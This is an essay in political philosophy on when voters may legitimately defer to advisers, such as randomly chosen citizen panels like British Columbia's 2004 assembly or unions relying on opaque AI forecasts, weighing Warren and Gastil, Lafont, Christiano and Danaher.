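In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, Warren and Gastil (2015) argue that deciding to trust someone is itself a judgement, which a voter can make well or badly. Her trust is warranted if the adviser is competent and shares her interests. These are essentially Lupia and McCubbins's conditions, but Warren and Gastil pay more attention to the institutions that help people judge whether an adviser meets them.

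Patients can trust doctors without testing them because licensing bodies do the testing, and rules against conflicts of interest help people trust courts and auditors. Politicians are harder for voters to judge, but voters can compare their records and vote them out. Voters get little or no institutional help in deciding whose advice to trust on contested political questions, and the people who know most about these questions usually want one side to win. Warren and Gastil think randomly chosen citizen panels could provide advice voters can trust, because their members study the issue without having a campaign to win. A voter who trusts such a panel can save her own effort for questions on which no adviser deserves her trust.

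### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont argues against proposals that ask citizens to defer blindly to a majority, to experts or to a randomly chosen group. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics, Lafont (2020) calls deference blind if a person has no reason to expect the adviser's decision to match the one she would make herself, after reflection and with the relevant information. Ignorance alone doesn't make deference blind in this sense. A voter who knows nothing about state spending limits but shares Sanders's views on taxes isn't deferring blindly when she follows him.

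A voter who has misjudged her adviser is not deferring blindly, since "being wrong is not the same as being blind". A voter fooled by a front group could therefore pass Lafont's test but fail Lupia's.

Lafont rejects Warren and Michael MacKenzie's suggestion that voters with no opinion on a measure could follow a citizen panel. If the panel mirrors the public, some of its members will share a given voter's values and others won't. Unless the panel is unanimous, Lafont argues, the voter has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does.

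Being able to stop deferring at any time isn't enough either. By that standard, Lafont says, a country could hand all its decisions to a dictator and remain a democracy as long as it could take them back. It also isn't enough that the decision is probably correct. Suppose a voter accepts that gene editing of embryos should be legal because a reliable majority says so. The majority might think editing is harmless, or that it is risky but worth the risk. These reasons have different implications for the next law, so she can't tell what else she should believe. Lafont thinks she can obey such a decision but can't make it her own. Laws also coerce people who have an equal right to make them, so the winning side owes the losing side reasons that address its actual views.

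The claim about panel majorities seems too strong. If 90 percent of a random panel supports a measure after studying it, a voter who has no reason to think she is unusual should expect that she probably would too. Lafont accepts similar reasoning elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Goodin asked about a citizen who defers to majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, it is the rule most likely to give her what she wants. For example, if three people each favour yes or no independently and with equal probability, each gets her way 75 percent of the time, because she loses only when both others disagree with her. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly, and the same seems true of a voter who follows a large majority of a random panel.

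Lafont could reply that voters usually know how they differ from the average. Publishing how different kinds of panel members voted would help voters allow for those differences. On Measure 73, for instance, the panel's conservatives turned firmly against a measure that the Republican Party favoured, which gave conservative voters good reason to think they would have done the same had they served on it.

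A different problem with the argument about gene editing is that it also applies to deference that Lafont allows. The voter who follows Sanders doesn't know his reasons either, so she can't work out what else they commit her to. If that is acceptable because she expects to agree with him, then a voter can endorse a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

### British Columbia's vote on electoral reform

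In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly to consider changing its voting system. Organisers chose one man and one woman from each electoral district, almost at random, and excluded politicians and party professionals. Over ten months the members studied voting systems, held public hearings and deliberated. More than 90 percent of them backed the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates in districts that elect several representatives. The proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote in a referendum in May 2005, short of the 60 percent it needed.

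Most voters knew very little about the proposed system. In a survey by Fred Cutler and colleagues, described by Warren and Gastil, voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. About three fifths of voters mainly wanted to know whether its members were people like them. A more educated group also asked whether the members were competent. When the province voted again in 2009, voters had largely forgotten the assembly, and only 39 percent voted yes.

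Warren and Gastil conclude that the assembly worked as a trusted adviser. This is plausible, but people who followed its work may already have been keener on reform, and much else could have changed in four years. An assembly's support also doesn't guarantee success, since a new voting system proposed by a similar body in Ontario won only 37 percent of the vote. In the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, Mansbridge and colleagues note that the press there did less to explain how the assembly had worked.

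By Warren and Gastil's standard, voters who trusted the British Columbia assembly had good grounds for doing so. Its meetings were open and its materials were online, so anyone with doubts could check them. The 90 percent majority also gave most voters some reason to expect they would have agreed.

The assembly chose aims as well as a means, though. Its members first ranked the values that a voting system should serve, such as proportionality and fairness, and then looked for a system that served them. A voter who simply followed their recommendation left both choices to them. If she cared most about having a single local representative, their advice was probably wrong for her, however well they understood voting systems. She could have discovered this by reading the list of values, without learning how votes would be counted. Checking the aims and trusting the assembly on the rest would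 satisfy Christiano and answer much of Lafont's objection.

Bächtiger and Goldberg propose another compromise in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*. As Lafont describes it, voters would follow a panel that confirms what they already think, and would look into its arguments if they were unsure, if it contradicted them or if its majority was narrow. This is sensible, but Lafont points out that it leaves out the voter who has no opinion and doesn't intend to form one, the person MacKenzie and Warren had in mind.

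Lafont worries that such voters could make a policy look far more popular than it is, for example by raising its support from 65 to 80 percent, and so discourage its opponents. A rise that large would require about 43 percent of the votes to come from people who were simply following the panel, which is a lot but not impossible when so few people understand the proposal. It may be less likely where people are wary of panels. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil report experiments in three American states in which respondents were on average unsure about panels or leaned towards distrust.

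### When nobody can give the reasons

Voters in British Columbia could have asked assembly members why they chose the new system. If the hospital union opposes a measure because of an AI forecast that its analyst can't follow, voters may have nobody who can explain the reasons to them.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that this kind of reliance can make government less legitimate, even if the decisions themselves improve. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people can do and understand. He argues that decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

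Danaher thinks citizens need more than a rough idea of what a system is for, though they don't need to understand every detail. If an algorithm selects people for tax audits, citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it is meant to find likely tax evaders.

The threat seems smaller for a ballot measure. People still vote, and they can read the law they are voting on. Only the forecast behind the union's advice is opaque. But if most voters follow advisers who rely on such forecasts, they participate without comprehending much, and Danaher requires both participation and comprehension.

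One response is that little has changed. Hardin (2002), in *Street-level epistemology and democratic participation*, points out that we get most of our knowledge from people who got it from other people, and we could hardly live otherwise. But a determined voter could usually trace a claim back through those people to someone who had done the analysis and could defend it. Danaher adds that our existing dependence on experts is a compromise that we should reduce if we can.

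*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity isn't wrong in itself and undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. It also doubts that algorithms have such obligations in the relevant sense. Even if that is right, it doesn't excuse the union, because its leaders do have obligations to their members and can't fully account for their advice if they don't know what it is based on.

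Requiring people to review the algorithm wouldn't satisfy Danaher, because only experts could do it and the public would have to defer to them. Christiano would find this much less troubling, provided the experts dealt only with means. Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the other systems. Many voters now have something like this in a chatbot, but they still depend on the company that built it, and they may defer to the chatbot instead of to the union.

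Part of Christiano's division of labour can still work with AI advice. The union still shares its members' aims, and its opponents still want to expose its mistakes, although they may be using the same model. But the overlap in knowledge is lost where the analyst can't follow the AI. Experts who had tested the AI's record could perhaps act as the filter without understanding its forecasts, but this goes beyond Christiano's account, which assumes that the experts understand the theories they approve.

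The division of labour fails if voters can't tell whether the analysis served their aims. Christiano also expects citizens to judge how well their aims have been pursued, which they can't do if the AI's analysis depends on undisclosed choices about how many years to count or how to weigh jobs against hospital budgets. The union could largely fix this by publishing those choices, even if it couldn't explain the forecast.

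### Four standards

The disagreement is partly about how much a voter's consent requires. The table applies four possible standards to the British Columbia vote and to the union's AI-based advice.

| Standard | British Columbia, 2005 | Union relying on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The vote matches an informed choice | Probably for most who followed the assembly | Yes, if the analysis is right for the voter |
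| Voters can withdraw their trust | Yes | Yes, but they may not learn when they should |
| Someone can give the reasons on request | Yes | Only for parts of the analysis |
| The voter understands the reasons | Mostly no | No |

Everyone in this debate agrees that correct outcomes are not enough, since a wise dictator could provide them. Warren and Gastil want voters to have good grounds for their trust, a way to check it, and the ability to withdraw it. Danaher asks for reasons that citizens can examine, and *What Deliberative Democracy Means* similarly holds that people who impose a law on you must give you reasons you can comprehend. None of them requires every voter to understand every measure. Even Lafont allows voters to use information shortcuts, and a rule against shortcuts would disqualify most legislators' votes too.

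Reasons on request therefore seem the most important standard for AI advice, but a chatbot will always produce some, so they have to be the right kind. If it argues that a clause covers private hospitals and quotes the text, readers can judge the argument for themselves, whether or not the AI really reached its conclusion that way. A budget forecast is different if the only reason to believe it is that the system has usually been right. That may be enough for one person deciding what to believe, which is the question Lange addresses, but Danaher denies that it is enough to justify coercing somebody else.

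Insisting on fuller reasons could mean using worse forecasts, which would hurt hospitals. Danaher acknowledges this trade-off and doesn't recommend simply abandoning such systems. For a spending measure that voters can repeal, a good track record and openly stated aims may be enough. A measure like Oregon's longer prison sentences requires more. Lafont argues that a majority can't legitimately settle questions of fundamental rights just by outvoting the minority, and she values courts partly because they give the losing side specific reasons that it can challenge later. Telling a prisoner serving 25 years that an accurate model had recommended the measure would give them little to challenge.
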